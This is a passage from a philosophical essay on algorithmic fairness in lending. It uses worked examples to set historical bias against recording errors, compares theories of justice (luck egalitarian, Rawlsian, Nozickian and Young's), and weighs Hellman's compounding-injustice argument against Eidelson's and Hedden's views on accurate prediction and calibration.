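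| Historical bias (case 3) | group → actual finances ← finances without discrimination; actual finances → repayment |

The arrow from "group" leads to an entry in the lender's file for measurement bias and label bias, but for historical bias it leads to the person's actual finances, which then affect repayment. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of discrimination that limits people's job opportunities, so they earn less and default more often.

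They treat a historical difference much like a false entry, by estimating what people's features would have been in a fairer world and scoring them on those estimates. In case 3, suppose that without past discrimination 750 people in B would have savings, as in A, including everyone in B who has savings now. Half of the 500 people in B without savings would then have them. The corrected default risk for each of these 500 people is ½ × 10% + ½ × 50% = 30%, and the average for B falls to 20%, the same as for A.

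In case 1, the same kind of calculation gave the rate at which B's marked borrowers actually repaid. But in case 3, half of B's borrowers without savings will default, whatever score the lender gives them. The 30% is an estimate of how often they would default if their group had been treated fairly. Adriaensen and colleagues intend it as such, and suggest that these scores could give people opportunities despite their lower incomes. A lender might have good moral reasons to use the 30% to decide whom to approve, but it would be a mistake to use it to forecast losses.

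The correction is also harder to check than a correction for false entries. The lender can learn how many late-payment marks are false by asking for bank statements, but no document records the savings someone would have had in a different history, so the lender would need an estimate from economists or historians. Adriaensen and colleagues tested their correction for historical bias on artificial data, where they knew the "unbiased" values because they had generated them. Given the right probability of bias, the correction did about as well as a model trained on the unbiased data. A lender can't run the same test on real borrowers, because their unbiased values are unknown.

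### Errors relative to a target

Whether a gap is a recording error or a historical difference depends on what the record is supposed to measure, as with "days worked" as a measure of job stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to look for "legal ability", an aptitude for learning difficult legal material. Suppose that groups A and B have the same aptitude, but the members of B went to worse schools and score five points lower on average. The scores could accurately measure how well every applicant reads and reasons today and still have measurement bias when used to measure aptitude, because someone in B tends to score lower than an equally apt person in A.

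On either interpretation, part of a gap in scores can be an error. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for Black test-takers. If a question depends on cultural knowledge unrelated to verbal skill, the score can understate even an applicant's present ability. Better questions would remove that part of the gap but leave the part that comes from worse schooling.

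A college that wants students who are ready for its courses needs to know applicants' present ability. Friedler and colleagues describe two other aims it might have. It could look for people with high innate potential whatever their upbringing, or act as a social equaliser by admitting people from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. They draw on the economist John Roemer, who says that people should be held responsible for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. On this account, people can agree about fairness in general and still disagree about when in life opportunities should be equalised. Potential is a reasonable target for a college, which has several years to develop a student's talent, but a hospital that needs a surgeon next week has to look at present skill.

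Whether exam results need correcting can depend on what they are used for. Adriaensen and colleagues used data on 856 students, including annotators' guesses about who would pass an exam. Earlier researchers had primed the annotators to underrate male students. Adriaensen and colleagues treated the exam results as correct and the guesses as biased, and explicitly set aside any historical bias in who passes exams. This makes sense if the aim is to predict exam results, but a university looking for untapped talent might have to correct the exam results as well.

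Some records are incomplete on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues point out that American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on the type. A report that omits a twelve-year-old bankruptcy is an incomplete history of the borrower, but it complies with the rule on how long a past failure should count. Restoring the entry might improve the lender's predictions, but it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

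Two people who agree on every fact about B's savings and defaults can therefore disagree about whether the file in case 3 is "biased", because one wants the lender to predict repayment under present conditions and the other wants it to estimate repayment under fairer ones. More data won't settle this, since they disagree about what the lender should estimate. But once someone has chosen a target, whether the data contain an error is a question of fact. If a late-payment mark is supposed to show that someone paid late, the 200 false marks in case 1 are errors whatever anyone thinks of the lender's aims.

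### Can race be separated from income?

The causal graphs assume that a person's group is separate from their circumstances. This is easy to assume in the lending cases, because A and B are just labels. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that race and sex can't be separated from circumstances in this way. They compare race and sex to religion. Catholic beliefs and practices are part of being a Catholic, not effects of it in the way that a cough is an effect of a cold. It would therefore make little sense to ask how someone's life would differ if they stopped being a Catholic but kept the same beliefs and practices.

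Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about diagrams with an arrow from sex to a student's choice of department. Such a diagram implies that sex has this effect on its own, and that someone could remove the arrow without changing what sex means in society. They reject both implications. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains their view with the example of a hiring algorithm that has no information about sex but learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, and this is part of what being a man or a woman means there, the algorithm is already using sex when it uses the degree.

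The Encyclopedia raises the same problem for loans. A bank refuses a Black applicant and approves a white one with a higher income. If income is something that race affects, the bank can say that the two applicants differed in a relevant way. But if lower income is part of what it is to be Black in that society, comparing only applicants with equal incomes removes part of what the comparison was meant to study. On the strong form of this view, statistical comparisons based on a race column are useless for judging fairness between real social groups. A more modest form requires people who make such comparisons to state and defend the idea of race they rely on.

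Much of the dispute is about how to detect discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the usual causal test, in which a person faced discrimination if they would have been treated better had their race alone been different. Kohler-Hausmann (2018), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that this test is based on a mistaken understanding of race. Her objection does not depend on how hard it is to change someone's race in practice. She imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the social hierarchy that gives the capes their meaning.

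Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies to this earlier article that giving a cape and stick to someone who isn't a Royal would show whether people treat Royals differently on the pavement, though it wouldn't explain the hierarchy. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did something similar by sending employers comparable CVs with names that people associate with Black or white applicants, and found that the names affected who got a callback. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately common among Black Americans but which survey respondents didn't identify as Black. The experiment changed a signal of race, so no one had to imagine the same applicant living a whole life as a member of another race.

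Weinberger also argues that race can be a social construct without being reducible to such signals. The value people place on an authentic painting is a social construct too. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The result would show how much authenticity affects the price, even though being authentic involves more than being labeled authentic.

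This defence of the CV experiment is convincing, but it is less useful for historical differences. In a simple model that Weinberger takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, race can affect hiring directly, through the employer's reaction, or indirectly, because earlier discrimination kept the applicant from gaining qualifications. The CV experiment holds qualifications fixed, so it tests only the employer's reaction. Historical differences belong to the indirect path. Weinberger acknowledges that broader patterns of discrimination involve more than what individual employers or institutions do, and leaves these harder cases aside.

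The two sides also partly agree. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* criticises causal studies of discrimination but accepts that empirical tests are possible. It argues that such tests depend on a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment requires, and that researchers rarely state either. Weinberger agrees that deciding what counts as a signal of race takes sociological and moral judgement. He also accepts that the causal test can't settle some cases by itself, such as when an employer fires a man for being married to a man. The man would have kept his job as a woman married to a man but lost it as a woman married to a woman. The right comparison depends on whether sexual orientation belongs to the social category of sex and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination.

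This objection applies less to recording errors than to historical differences. To find the false marks in case 1, the lender counts the marks of people in each group who paid on time and compares the groups, without asking what anyone would have been like in the other group. Explaining a historical difference does require a claim about causes, but the cause doesn't have to be race itself. A historian can ask how much a bank's refusal to lend in certain neighbourhoods reduced the savings of the families who lived there. To answer, the historian has to compare what the families saved with what they would have saved if the bank had made the loans, and their race can stay the same in that comparison.

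## When a group difference is unjust

If a historian showed that banks had kept earlier generations of B from saving by refusing them loans, we would know why B defaults more often in case 3, but we would still need a reason to call the gap unjust. Political philosophers disagree about what makes an inequality unjust, and four of their theories lead to different conclusions about the lender's two groups.

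### Luck, birth, theft and social structure

Luck egalitarians, such as Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, object to inequalities for which people aren't responsible. As Binns explains, they accept a disadvantage that comes from a free choice with foreseeable consequences, or from an informed risk that turned out badly, but not one that comes from brute luck. Nobody in B chose to be born into a family that had suffered discrimination, so a luck egalitarian would call B's smaller savings unjust. They would also call it unjust that some people in A have no savings because they grew up poor. They wouldn't object if someone in either group had inherited money and lost it betting on horses.

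This test can be harsh on people who choose to help others. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describes Elizabeth Anderson's objection that luck egalitarians would not protect people who give up paid work to look after dependants. If women default more often because more of them have cut their hours to care for a sick parent, that gap is just under the simplest version of the theory. Jens Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen suggest fixing this by holding people responsible for creating a disadvantage but not for moving one from someone else to themselves. The parent's illness would have caused a disadvantage whatever the daughter did, and she only took it on herself.

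John Rawls allows more inequality than luck egalitarians do. As Hertweck and colleagues explain, he accepts inequalities that reflect people's different natural abilities and motivations, on two conditions. The social class people are born into must not influence the result, and society's institutions must make the prospects of its least advantaged members as good as possible. A gifted programmer may therefore earn more than a clerk if the arrangement also benefits the people at the bottom. A luck egalitarian would object that nobody deserves their talent. In case 3, B's members have less because of the families they were born into, so the gap fails Rawls's condition about class. Rawls applies his principles to the "basic structure" of society, meaning institutions such as the legal system and the market, so he would direct the complaint at those institutions rather than at one lender.

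Robert Nozick thought that the justice of a distribution depends on its history. Pomona College's *Nozick on Justice* lists his three kinds of principle, which cover how people may acquire goods, how they may transfer them, and how to rectify an unjust acquisition or transfer. On this view, if officials seized land from B's grandparents, the gap in savings is unjust until somebody makes up for the loss. If private banks declined to lend to them, a follower of Nozick may find no injustice in the gap, because the banks used neither force nor fraud.

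People who look for wrongdoers can also miss an injustice, according to the political theorist Iris Marion Young. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a sales clerk with two children who has to move because a developer is converting her building. She can't afford to live near her job, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car and finds a small apartment 45 minutes' drive away. The landlord, like most others, wants a deposit of three months' rent. Sandy no longer has the money, and she may end up homeless.

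Nobody in the story treats Sandy badly, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. Young still considers her situation unjust because it has social causes. The normal workings of markets, planning rules and banks predictably leave some people without decent housing, whereas being struck by lightning is bad luck. (Many luck egalitarians would want society to compensate people for both.) On Young's view, B's position in case 3 could be unjust even if everyone who discriminated is dead and every bank and landlord now treats all applicants alike, because ordinary rules about deposits and fees disadvantage people without savings and make it harder for them to start saving.

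Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use Young's idea to define AI bias. In their view, it exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. The process can begin before anyone collects data. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. Lin and Chen also warn that a system can perform equally well for every group and still reproduce an unjust structure. The lender's savings model may be an example, since it is calibrated for both groups but leads the lender to approve a larger share of A.

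However, Lin and Chen describe the injustice in terms of "undeserved burdens" and "unearned benefits". To apply their definition, we still need to know which burdens people deserve, which is much of what the other theorists disagree about.

The table applies the four theories to histories that could each have produced the lender's file in case 3. Followers of a theory might dispute some of the entries.

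| Why B has smaller savings | Luck egalitarians | Rawls | Nozick | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials seized land from B's grandparents | Unjust | Unjust | Unjust until somebody rectifies it | Unjust |
| Private banks refused to lend to B's grandparents | Unjust | Unjust | Probably just | Unjust |
| A flood destroyed the homes of B's grandparents | Unjust if society could have made up the loss | Unjust if B's children start with worse chances | Just | Unjust if ordinary rules then keep B poor |
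| People in B had the same means and chances as A but preferred to spend | Just | Just | Just | Probably just |

The theories agree about the seized land and, more or less, about the free choice to spend. They can also agree about real societies. Hertweck and colleagues think American society today is arguably very unjust by both luck egalitarian and Rawlsian standards. To know what all four theories imply for case 3, we would need to know what kind of discrimination B suffered.

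### The responsibility argument

The bank in Binns's example thought it unfair to penalise women either for clerks' leniency towards men or for the unpredictable expenses of single parents. Hertweck and colleagues reconstruct a line of reasoning that covers both. Applied to loans, it goes like this:

1. It is unfair for people to bear a cost because of something they aren't responsible for.
2. People aren't responsible for errors in their records.
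3. So it is unfair for those errors to cost them a loan.
4. People aren't responsible for the circumstances they were born into and grew up in, which shape their abilities and behaviour.
5. So it is unfair for the effects of those circumstances to cost them a loan.

If this is right, the false late-payment marks in case 1 and the missing savings in case 3 are unfair for the same reason. Hertweck and colleagues mention in passing a second reason to object to false marks. If two people have done equally well and a faulty record makes one look better, the other loses something they merit just as much. Borrowers in B without savings can't make that complaint, because half of them will default. Someone who objects to false marks only on grounds of merit can therefore accept step 3 and reject step 5.

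Step 1 is also too broad. An airline that turns down a blind applicant for a pilot's job disadvantages him for something he isn't responsible for, and few people would call that unfair. The argument also applies equally to people in A who grew up poor, so it gives the lender no special reason to compare A with B rather than rich families with poor ones.

Hertweck and colleagues accept that the argument is too broad. They conclude that only *unjust* influences on people's abilities require correction, and use several examples to show that some influences are just.

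### Can a difference between whole groups be just?

Personal choice is the simplest example. Two people with the same potential and opportunities may end up with different abilities because one practised and the other didn't. Unless free choice is an illusion, they are at least partly responsible for the difference.

A gap between large groups with equal potential is harder to explain by choice, because individual differences should mostly average out. If each person in A and B independently had the same chance of building up savings, the shares with savings in two groups of 1,000 would rarely differ by more than five percentage points. In case 3 they differ by 25. Hertweck and colleagues consider the objection that something must be causing such a gap, and that the individuals can't be responsible for it.

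They first reply with the example of parents who read bedtime stories to their children. Suppose this raises the children's IQ and is more common in some cultures than in others. Some philosophers hold that an inequality parents cause in this way is never unjust. If they are right, a gap between groups can be just even though the groups have equal potential and no child chose their parents. Luck egalitarians have to disagree, because children whose parents didn't read to them are worse off through no fault of their own.

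Their other reply is the example of a health service that spends more on an inherited disease in the population where it is most common. A luck egalitarian would approve, because the spending reduces a disadvantage nobody chose. The example shows that an unequal influence on people's lives can be just, but not that a gap between groups with equal potential can be, because the groups in the example differ in potential from the start.

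Another possible reply keeps the link between justice and responsibility. Young men speed more often than young women. Something must explain the difference, perhaps upbringing or biology, and no driver is responsible for that cause. Yet most people hold each speeding driver responsible for speeding. A cause that makes a choice more common in one group doesn't necessarily excuse the people who make that choice, though a luck egalitarian might say it reduces their responsibility.

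The same could be true of savings. Suppose that people in B have the same incomes as people in A but save less because they give a tenth of their income to the poor as a religious duty. They grew up with this belief, and as adults they think it is right. It would be odd to tell them that their smaller savings are an injustice. But under Thaysen and Albertsen's proposal, they might deserve some protection from the consequences because they gave up money to help others, even though nobody wronged them.

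A group difference can therefore be just even when the groups have equal potential, but only if we accept some influences that people didn't choose, such as their parents' habits, or hold people responsible for choices that their upbringing made more likely. Neither justification applies to case 3 as described, where past discrimination explains the gap.

### Does calling an algorithm biased impose egalitarianism?

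Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) argue in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* that many accusations of algorithmic bias depend on contested theories of justice and are therefore wrong to make. In one of their examples, which closely resembles case 3, a bank's algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority, but the disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. The minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm biased because injustice shaped its data, and others would say it isn't biased because it predicts repayment accurately.

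The objection starts from the point that when a regulator, an ethics committee or a campaigner calls an algorithm biased, they are demanding that somebody fix it or stop using it. Muralidharan and colleagues hold that people who exert this kind of power over others may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are pushing others around, just as they would be by demanding that everyone keep the Sabbath.

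Common definitions of algorithmic bias refer to "inequities" or "unfair outcomes". Muralidharan and colleagues think these definitions assume egalitarianism, by which they mean the view that equality is valuable in itself. They think this view is open to reasonable doubt. One reason is the levelling-down objection, that an egalitarian must see something good in making the rich worse off even when it helps nobody. Prioritarians instead care most about improving the lives of the worst off, and sufficientarians care about whether everyone has enough. Libertarians think a distribution is unjust only if it results from wrongs such as force, theft or deception.

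Muralidharan and colleagues use the example of an algorithm that screens diabetics for a serious eye disease to show how these views differ. Trained staff catch 90% of cases. The algorithm catches 97% in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else, so it helps both groups but creates a gap. A strict egalitarian would forbid it, and a moderate one would see something wrong with it. A prioritarian could accept it, and a sufficientarian or a libertarian might see nothing wrong at all. If the algorithm caught only 89% of cases in group M, all of these views would give some reason to object to using it on everyone. Even a libertarian could object that the doctor had deceived patients who expected the normal standard of care.

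They also reject the assumption that anyone who contributes to an unjust situation acts wrongly. They therefore define an algorithm as biased against a group if it is less accurate for that group, using it violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of distributive justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that the violation involves the algorithm's users shirking their responsibilities.

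In cases like the bank's, the condition about accuracy gives different answers depending on how accuracy is measured. If accuracy means calibration, the lender's savings model in case 3 is equally accurate for both groups, so it can't be biased, no matter how B came to have less. If accuracy means the share of correct decisions, the lender is right about 80% of A and only 70% of B. The definition was supposed to avoid controversial assumptions, but people also dispute which of these measures to use.

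Calling the *gap* unjust is also easier to justify than calling the algorithm biased. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that some American wealth comes from slavery, white supremacist intimidation and laws that restricted Black people's right to take part in the market. Libertarians can condemn inequalities that result from these wrongs. If B lost its savings in a similar way, the gap would be unjust under all four theories in the table, and saying so in public wouldn't impose egalitarianism on anyone.

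Another reply is that the bank also owes a justification. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that people who make decisions with automated systems must justify the results to those affected, and uses the democratic ideal of public reason to say what kind of justification they should give. An applicant in B could reasonably reject the principle that loans should depend only on her present finances. Muralidharan and colleagues could answer that refusing a loan isn't a moral demand. But the refusal may restrict her life more than an accusation of bias restricts the bank, so it is unclear why only the accuser should have to satisfy everyone. When reasonable theories conflict, Muralidharan and colleagues' rule selects the least demanding one, which tends to protect existing arrangements.

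Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, doubts that public reason is enough. She argues that we need to audit the implicit moral assumptions of the societies that build and use algorithms. If nearly everyone believed that women were bad with money, for example, a bank could easily get agreement to refuse them loans. This worry applies less to Muralidharan and colleagues, who count a disagreement as reasonable only if it would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated to do right. This standard makes their rule hard to apply, because nobody knows which theories of justice would count as reasonable under it. They acknowledge that if the more permissive theories turned out to be unreasonable, their definition of bias would become more egalitarian.

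Their rule doesn't apply to philosophical debate, or to a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use. A lender that wants to know whether the gap in its records is unjust can use whichever theory it finds most convincing.

### What causal evidence can show

All four theories make the justice of a gap depend at least partly on its causes. Binns argues that philosophers therefore need history, sociology and economics to judge real cases. But the theories require different evidence. A luck egalitarian needs to know whether people in B had a real choice about saving, while a follower of Rawls might compare equally talented children from rich and poor families. A follower of Nozick needs a record of who took what from whom. Young would examine how present rules and markets limit the options of people without savings, and she doubts that anyone can trace each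 part of the result to particular people's actions.

The gap in defaults disappears once the lender controls for savings. It may still be unjust, because discrimination may be the reason that group B has smaller savings.

To find out, a researcher might compare families on either side of a boundary that banks once drew around areas where they refused to lend. Suppose the comparison shows that the refusals account for 15 points of the 25-point gap in savings. People without savings are 40 points more likely to default, so the refusals would account for about six points of the ten-point gap in defaults. The other four points could come from discrimination at work, different habits, or something else. It would be a mistake to attribute them to free choice just because they are unexplained.

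Even a perfect study couldn't show whether the banks' refusals were unjust, since a follower of Nozick could accept every number and still deny that they were unjust. It also couldn't identify which of the people in B without savings would have had some if the past had been fairer.

### Who should have to prove it?

When the evidence doesn't settle whether the rest of the gap is unjust, somebody has to decide what to assume. Under the public-justification argument, the person who alleges bias has the burden of proof, so at most six of the ten points in the example above would count as unjust. Binns notes that decision-makers sometimes do the opposite and use the whole difference between groups as a rough measure of discrimination, which would count all ten points.

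A gap too large to be due to chance must have a systematic cause, and where a group has a documented history of discrimination, that history is a likely cause. It then seems fair to ask for evidence from anyone who says the gap reflects free choices. But some systematic causes are innocent, like the religious giving above, and presuming injustice would mean counting the gaps they produce as unjust too.

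American employment guidelines from 1978 offer a compromise. Under their rule of thumb, as Hertweck and colleagues describe it, an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires one group at less than four fifths of the rate of another. The lender's approval rates of 50% and 75% would fail this test if they were hiring rates. Under American law, an employer could usually defend itself by showing that its selection method predicts who will do the job well, and nobody would have to show why the groups' skills differ.

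Binns thinks organisations can't apply fairness measures meaningfully without making contestable assumptions about the causes of a gap. He also asks whether organisations should have the power to make those assumptions. A bank has a financial interest in the answer, and so do its applicants. Binns suggests some decision-makers may conclude they shouldn't use a predictor at all.

The burden of proof should also depend on how the answer will be used. A court that orders a bank to compensate a family needs good evidence that the bank caused the family's loss. Young calls this the liability model of responsibility, and she thinks it is a poor guide to injustices that many people produce together. A government considering a savings scheme for B can act on weaker evidence, because it isn't blaming anyone and a mistake would do less harm.

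The people with the best access to the evidence should have to produce it. A lender can check whether its records are accurate, so it shouldn't expect customers to prove that they aren't. Historians and public bodies can study how a group came to have less. An individual applicant can rarely show what her grandparents would have saved if a bank had lent to them, and a rule requiring that proof would exclude most people whose families did lose out.

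## Whether an unjust cause counts against using an accurate prediction

Suppose historians have settled the facts in case 3 and everyone agrees that the gap is unjust. Banks wronged the members of B, who have smaller savings as a result, and the lender's model correctly predicts that half of the people without savings will default. The lender took no part in that wrong, but it still has to decide whether the wrong gives it a reason to approve someone it would otherwise refuse.

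### Making an old wrong worse

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that an unjust cause does count against using an accurate prediction. Past injustice may also give people duties to reform institutions or compensate victims, but her principle is about ordinary dealings with victims, such as selling them insurance or reading their job applications.

Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes records inaccurate from injustice that changes people's lives in ways that are recorded accurately, as in case 3. She thinks better data collection should gradually reduce the inaccuracies but won't help with the second kind of injustice.

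Her main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, even if they leave, so a life insurer that sets its prices by risk will charge Amy more. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. The insurer takes the abuse as its reason for charging Amy more.
2. The higher price adds to the harm that the abuse has done her.
3. Using an injustice in this way and adding to its harm *compounds* the injustice, and this counts morally against the act.

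The insurer therefore has a moral reason not to charge Amy more, even though the higher price would be accurate. The risk tools used in criminal justice can rely on similar information. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, experiences of domestic violence and parental neglect can raise a person's score.

Few companies base decisions on an injustice itself, so Hellman widens the first premise to include decisions based on its direct effects. She imagines Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because the state unjustly underfunded her school. An employer turns her down only because she lacks those skills. Hellman thinks it still bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, because it chooses its hiring criteria and how to weight them.

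More data may not help a lender avoid this. In another of Hellman's examples, Darnell earns less than he should because employers discriminate against him. A lender stops using income and has a computer look for other predictors, and it finds credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged his credit, the stress of discrimination can harm health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. Hellman wants researchers to look for predictors that injustice has affected less, and she warns that an algorithm won't find them unless its designers direct it to.

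Other reasons can outweigh the one Hellman's principle gives. Someone whose partner is violent may leave him even if his violence stems from abuse he suffered himself. Employers have good reasons to want skilled workers, and Hellman allows that her principle may change the decision only for applicants who fall just short. She thinks the reason is strong enough in Amy's case. However, an insurer that spread the cost of fair treatment over all its customers would lose business to cheaper rivals, so a law may have to bind every insurer. Hellman cites a count of 42 American states that ban at least some forms of insurance discrimination against abuse victims.

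A lender rarely knows whether injustice caused a particular applicant's situation. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason is weaker when the connection is less likely. If half of the 500 people in B without savings would have had some but for the discrimination, then refusing one of them has about an even chance of compounding an injustice. (If the banks wronged only the applicants' grandparents, the argument needs a further premise, that the grandchildren are victims too.)

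### Eidelson's objections

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) agrees that accurate decisions can be morally troubling but doubts that Hellman has correctly explained why. He thinks her examples are persuasive because they involve other wrongs.

One concern is indifference to people who are already badly off. Amy has suffered an undeserved harm, and many people think we should avoid adding to the burdens of anyone in that position. But this concern applies equally to someone whose bad luck had no human cause, and it doesn't depend on the insurer's reasons.

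The decision may also be objectionable because of what it expresses. By treating abuse as just another variable, the insurer may appear to accept it, especially if victims already have grounds to suspect that powerful people don't take abuse seriously. Eidelson thinks such a decision can be wrong even when it doesn't compound an earlier injustice. He imagines an employer who rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalisation about Black applicants' qualifications. The applicant has suffered little racial injustice, so the rejection adds nothing to an earlier harm, but it seems objectionable for much the same reason.

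Eidelson then describes a case without this kind of expression. A state gives prisoners a personality test and keeps those with violent tendencies in prison longer. One prisoner fails only because he suffered abuse as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and the state has no interest in how he came to be violent. Eidelson thinks the state owes him what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for his situation.

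Hellman's definition exempts some people who knowingly make an injustice worse. A competitor who opens near a shopkeeper struggling after a robbery does not compound the wrong, as long as neither the robbery nor the shopkeeper's difficulties are the reason for opening. Eidelson asks why the state that uses the personality test is different, since child abuse plays no part in its reasoning either.

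In her reply, which Eidelson quotes, Hellman maintains that such acts are wrong whatever they express, and suggests that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. She accepts that racial inequality is harmful and that people have reason not to entrench it, but denies that this fully explains what is troubling about algorithmic predictions. Eidelson answers that we should test our intuitions about general principles as well as about cases.

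Suppose two loan applicants have no savings and the same 50% risk of default, one because a bank cheated their family and the other because their family lost everything in a flood. Eidelson thinks the lender owes both the same concern. Hellman is confident only that the lender should avoid compounding the injustice to the first applicant, though she leaves open the possibility that we should avoid compounding misfortune as well. If misfortune counted just as much, her principle would come close to a general concern for people who are badly off through no fault of their own. Only its condition about the lender's reasons would then set it apart, and Eidelson finds that condition the hardest part to justify.

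### The harm in the pattern

Eidelson's own objection to accurate sorting is about its effects on society. He argues that patterned inequality, which follows socially salient lines such as race or sex, is worse than the same amount of inequality spread at random.

If employers know that a visible group has fewer skills on average, they may use membership in it as an easy way to estimate skill. Its members then have less reason to train, which widens the gap and seems to confirm the stereotype. Segregation adds to the disadvantage because people often find jobs and other opportunities through neighbours and relatives, and members of a disadvantaged group have fewer to pass on. Stigma can also make other people less sympathetic, which Eidelson illustrates by contrasting the American responses to crack cocaine in Black communities and to opioids in white ones.

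Eidelson thinks the case for reducing a pattern of disadvantage would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen without any wrongdoing. Perfect predictions wouldn't remove the problem, because disadvantage makes people less likely to do well. Imperfect predictions make it worse, since members of a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to look less promising beforehand than other people who would succeed.

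This objection depends on what a change in policy would do. If a bank relaxed its lending rules and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the pattern could get worse. Eidelson's argument would then support keeping the original rules, even though they approve fewer Black applicants.

The table shows some cases in which the two accounts give different answers.

| Decision | Does it compound an injustice? | Does it sustain patterned inequality? |
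|---|---|---|
| A lender refuses a man in A who has no savings because a guardian stole them | Yes | No |
| An employer rejects the wealthy recent immigrant because of a racial generalisation | No, or hardly | Yes |
| A prison requires guards to be tall, which excludes most women | No, because the difference in height is biological | Yes |
| A lender refuses people in a group that became poorer without anyone wronging it | No | Yes, if the group is socially salient |

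The man in the first row is a problem for anyone who relies on patterned inequality alone. He belongs to no disadvantaged group, and approving his loan would not change the pattern. Eidelson can say that the lender should care about him because he is badly off, but not that the theft itself matters. Hellman's account works less well for the other rows, which is a serious weakness if it is meant to explain discrimination law in general. The two concerns are compatible, and a lender could give weight to both.

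Eidelson concedes that his objection may not apply to part of Hellman's account. Idaho law once gave men preference over women as administrators of estates. Men may well have had more business experience in 1970, but only because society had steered women away from business. Sex was a useful guide to experience because of that injustice, whereas the personality test would be useful without any injustice.

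*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) bases a test on a similar contrast. Before acting on a piece of evidence, we should ask whether it would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. The paper finds that a predictive policing algorithm fails the test and a camera-based system passes, and concludes that evidence that fails is more problematic to use for punishment. Refusing a loan isn't a punishment, but the test gives different results for two columns in the third lender's file. In a fairer world, people without savings would still default more often, but belonging to B wouldn't help predict repayment.

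### Coins and rooms

Other philosophers think that the injustice in such cases lies in society and that an accurate predictor can be perfectly fair. Hedden (2021) defends a version of this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, using an example from which he has removed every possible source of unfairness.

Each person gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. A predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could do better. In the version below, the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled.

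| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct predictions | 80% | 60% |

The rooms have the same base rate, yet the predictor fails ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, including statistical parity and error-rate parity. It fails them because room B happens to contain more coins that are hard to predict. If the predictor is fair, none of those ten criteria can be necessary for fairness.

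Hedden's argument rules out every criterion except calibration. He also argues for calibration directly, because without it the same score would be evidence of a different risk depending on the person's group. He says calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, which fits the earlier example of a bank that uses calibrated neighbourhood scores to turn away creditworthy applicants.

In a second version, the predictor scores real people on real features, which some of them may have because of injustice. The experimenter again assigns them to rooms at random. Hedden argues that the predictor still isn't unfair to anyone *because of their room*, even if injustice caused some of their features. He admits that race, unlike a room, affects people's features and has been a basis of oppression. But one fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary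 for fairness.

He compares the practical question to whether a city should charge people for driving at rush hour. The charge burdens poor drivers most, but a government can keep it and cut their income tax. Similarly, it may be better to leave a fair predictor unchanged and pay reparations, reform the courts or change how people use the scores.

Hedden allows that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that if they are, there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair predictor. His view therefore conflicts with Hellman's and Eidelson's less than it appears to, because he is mainly discussing the prediction and they object to what a lender does to people in B. Hellman could accept that the 50% score is fair and still say that the lender has a reason to approve the loan.

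Some critics deny that calibration is necessary. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that in ordinary hiring we don't take a lack of calibration to show unfair bias, and finds no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden that argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness criteria.

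### Matching the base rates

Benjamin Eva also ties fairness to accuracy but proposes a different criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva starts from the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

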